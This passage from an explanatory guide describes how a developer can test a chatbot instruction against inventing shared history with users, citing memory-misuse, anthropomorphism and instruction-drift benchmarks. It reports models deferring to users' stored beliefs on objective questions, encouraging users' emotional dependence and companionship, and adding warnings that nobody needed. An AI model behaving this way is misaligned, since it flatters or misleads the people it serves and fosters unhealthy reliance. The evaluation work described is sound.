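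Some results would change if the developer ran the same prompt again, so the six openings that worsened don't prove that the instruction did harm. A second run without the instruction would show how many results change this way. The interval also doesn't account for errors by the judge. If the instruction makes assumptions subtler and the judge misses the subtle ones, the measured improvement will be too large.

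The example assumes a starting rate of 15%, but the real rate may be much lower. At 1%, 200 openings would produce about two failures, too few to show an improvement. Even zero failures in 200 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

Now suppose that in the second set, the model ignores a stated fact in 4 of 100 conversations without the instruction and in 15 of 100 with it. Over-correction has risen by 11 percentage points. The confidence interval depends on how many conversations changed in each direction, but at its widest it runs from about 3 to 19 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase.

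The instruction has therefore reduced one fault by 9 points and increased another by 11. If both faults mattered equally, it would do more good than harm only in a product where more than 55% of conversations resembled the first set. But the faults seldom matter equally. For example, recommending barley to someone who has mentioned coeliac disease is much worse than saying "as we discussed" to a stranger.

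A developer with these results should revise the instruction, perhaps by adding an example of using a stated fact, and then repeat both parts of the test with new messages. Reusing the old messages would favour wording that happened to suit them.

### Benchmarks of misused memory

Published benchmarks suggest that this trade-off is common. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with 500 pairs, each consisting of a message and a list of stored facts about an invented user. Of these, 200 tested whether the model would bring in a fact from an unrelated part of the user's life, 200 tested whether it would bend an objective answer towards the user's stored beliefs, and 100 tested whether it could use a relevant fact.

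One user with a fear of deep water asked for documentaries about deep-sea exploration. Models brought up the phobia and gave a warning, which was unnecessary because watching a documentary doesn't require going into the water.

| Pulipaka and colleagues: failure rate | Used an irrelevant fact | Deferred to a stored belief | Missed a useful fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
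| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of all 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The first two columns overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for messages that made models fail and counted one bad reply out of three as a failure. Comparing the columns is more useful. GPT-4o seldom used an irrelevant fact, but it also missed more than half of the useful ones, so part of its good score may come from making little use of memory.

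Pulipaka and colleagues tried four other memory prompts on five models. A restrictive prompt told the model to ignore memories unless it strictly needed them, which reduced misuse but also made the model miss useful facts. A permissive prompt, which encouraged personal details in every reply, had the opposite effect. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a third prompt based on the judges' scoring rules.

The fourth prompt, which an automatic procedure wrote after seeing examples of failures, gave the best balance. It told the model to sort memories into those that were directly relevant, those that should affect only tone, and those it should ignore, and it included one good and one bad example. Most of the benefit was in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the other three models continued to defer to stored beliefs. A first-meeting instruction that works on one model may likewise do little on another.

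Filtering the memories before the model read them over-corrected. When the software included only memories very similar to the user's message, the use of irrelevant facts fell from 50% to zero, but the share of useful facts missed rose from 20% to 97%.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured a wider range of faults with 1,700 questions based on long conversations. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26% to 61%. The questions most relevant to invented shared history asked about plausible but false versions of the user's past. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 out of 100 for resisting these when it had no memory, and between 22 and 27 with four memory systems. Having true notes about a user seems to have made the model more likely to accept false claims about them.

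Several remedies improved GPT-4o-mini's scores by up to 20%, including a reminder to check whether a memory was relevant. These remedies often lowered its accuracy on a separate test of recall, by up to 8.5%. Asking it to criticise its use of memory kept recall stable but improved its scores only slightly.

A plain reminder may also be too weak. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) told every model to judge whether a stored preference applied to the request. For example, a liking for music with a strong beat shouldn't affect a request for something to fall asleep to. People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time, while the four models did so 6% to 38% of the time. The paper reports that more capable models did worse, and GPT-5 did score lower than GPT-4.1, but the pattern isn't consistent because the smallest model scored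 lowest.

Feng and colleagues had more success when they had models consider how a user with a particular aim would have worded the request. For example, someone who wanted sleep music with a strong beat would probably have said so. This improved the models' accuracy by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of a set of bad replies from a commercial assistant.

These benchmarks mostly use a fixed standard for when a personal detail is welcome. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead asks users to judge replies that use stored memories about them in different ways. A developer could do the same in the second part of the test, since only the user knows whether a reminder of last month's bread was helpful.

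### Relationship claims over many turns

A test that stops after one reply can miss assumptions that develop later. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots, each in 960 five-turn conversations with a model playing the user. It looked for 14 human-like behaviours, including claims about the chatbot's own past and explicit references to a friendship or romance with the user. For nine of the 14, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn.

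The study also used judge models in a better way. Three models from different companies rated each reply three times, and the researchers counted a behaviour only if at least two of the models found it. The models agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. All three models could still miss the same behaviour, so human labels are still needed.

Ibrahim and colleagues also showed that a system prompt can change this kind of language. They wrote one prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro act more human and another that made it act less human, then had 1,101 people talk to one version or the other. On average, people rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. However, the prompts didn't target false claims about the user, and a chatbot that sounds less human can still assume, without being told, that the user sells bread.

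Other benchmarks test how chatbots respond to users who seek closeness. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) used 368 single messages, and every model tested encouraged companionship more often than it set boundaries. In Singh and colleagues' longer conversations, when the user pushed for a relationship in every way the study covered, six of the eight chatbots encouraged it significantly more than in the control conversations. The two Claude models did not, although this result comes from the main judge alone.

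A first-meeting instruction also has to work with people who only want an answer. A developer could adapt Ibrahim and colleagues' method to have the simulated user ask ordinary follow-up questions about the sourdough starter, then check whether the chatbot begins to talk as if the two knew each other.

### Whether the instruction fades

As a conversation grows, more text separates the system prompt from the reply. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 11 models followed rules from real chats, such as avoiding all pronouns, over 50 turns. When the user gave one rule in the first message, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. Accuracy for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by no more than 12%.

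The number of rules mattered too. Average accuracy fell by 38% with three rules from the start, and by 63% when the user added rules one at a time. The sample instruction in the previous section has eight lines, several of which contain more than one rule, so a shorter version might work for longer.

These figures may not apply to a first-meeting instruction. In Canaverde and colleagues' conversations, the user set rules about form and style, and the model could break them in any reply. A rule against inventing a shared past matters only when the model would otherwise have invented one.

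An instruction's effect can fade well before turn 50. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. That study suggests that drift occurs because the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. Asking the model whether it remembers the instruction wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model can recall a rule correctly and still fail to follow it (*When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, 2026).

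Repeating the rule often helps. In one example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small Llama model had begun to exceed a word limit, and a reminder at the fourth turn brought it back within the limit. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. In Canaverde and colleagues' tests, replacing an old rule with a new one also returned accuracy to its starting level, but accuracy then fell faster than before.

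A reminder may not undo the effect of earlier turns in the conversation. Chen got small open models either to encourage a user's dependence or to keep clear boundaries, then replaced the original system prompt with a generic one. Both kinds of conversation continued with identical neutral messages, but they stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. Removing the turns that had shifted the model's behaviour reversed the shift. When those turns stayed in the context, the model showed almost no recovery.

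Chen's conversations were mostly artificial, and the study concerned emotional dependence, so the result may not apply to assumed familiarity. If it does, a chatbot that has spent ten turns advising on an imaginary bakery may not stop when software inserts another reminder that the chatbot has never met the user. A correction from the user might work better, or the developer might have to remove the false statements from the context.

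To check whether the instruction's effect fades, the developer can extend some of the 200 openings to 20 turns, using the same user messages under both prompts, and score the first, tenth and twentieth replies. The developer can also test a version that repeats the instruction before each reply. The user will have revealed more by the twentieth turn, so more of what the chatbot says about them will have support. The labellers should count only the user's own statements and reliable notes as support, not the chatbot's earlier guesses.
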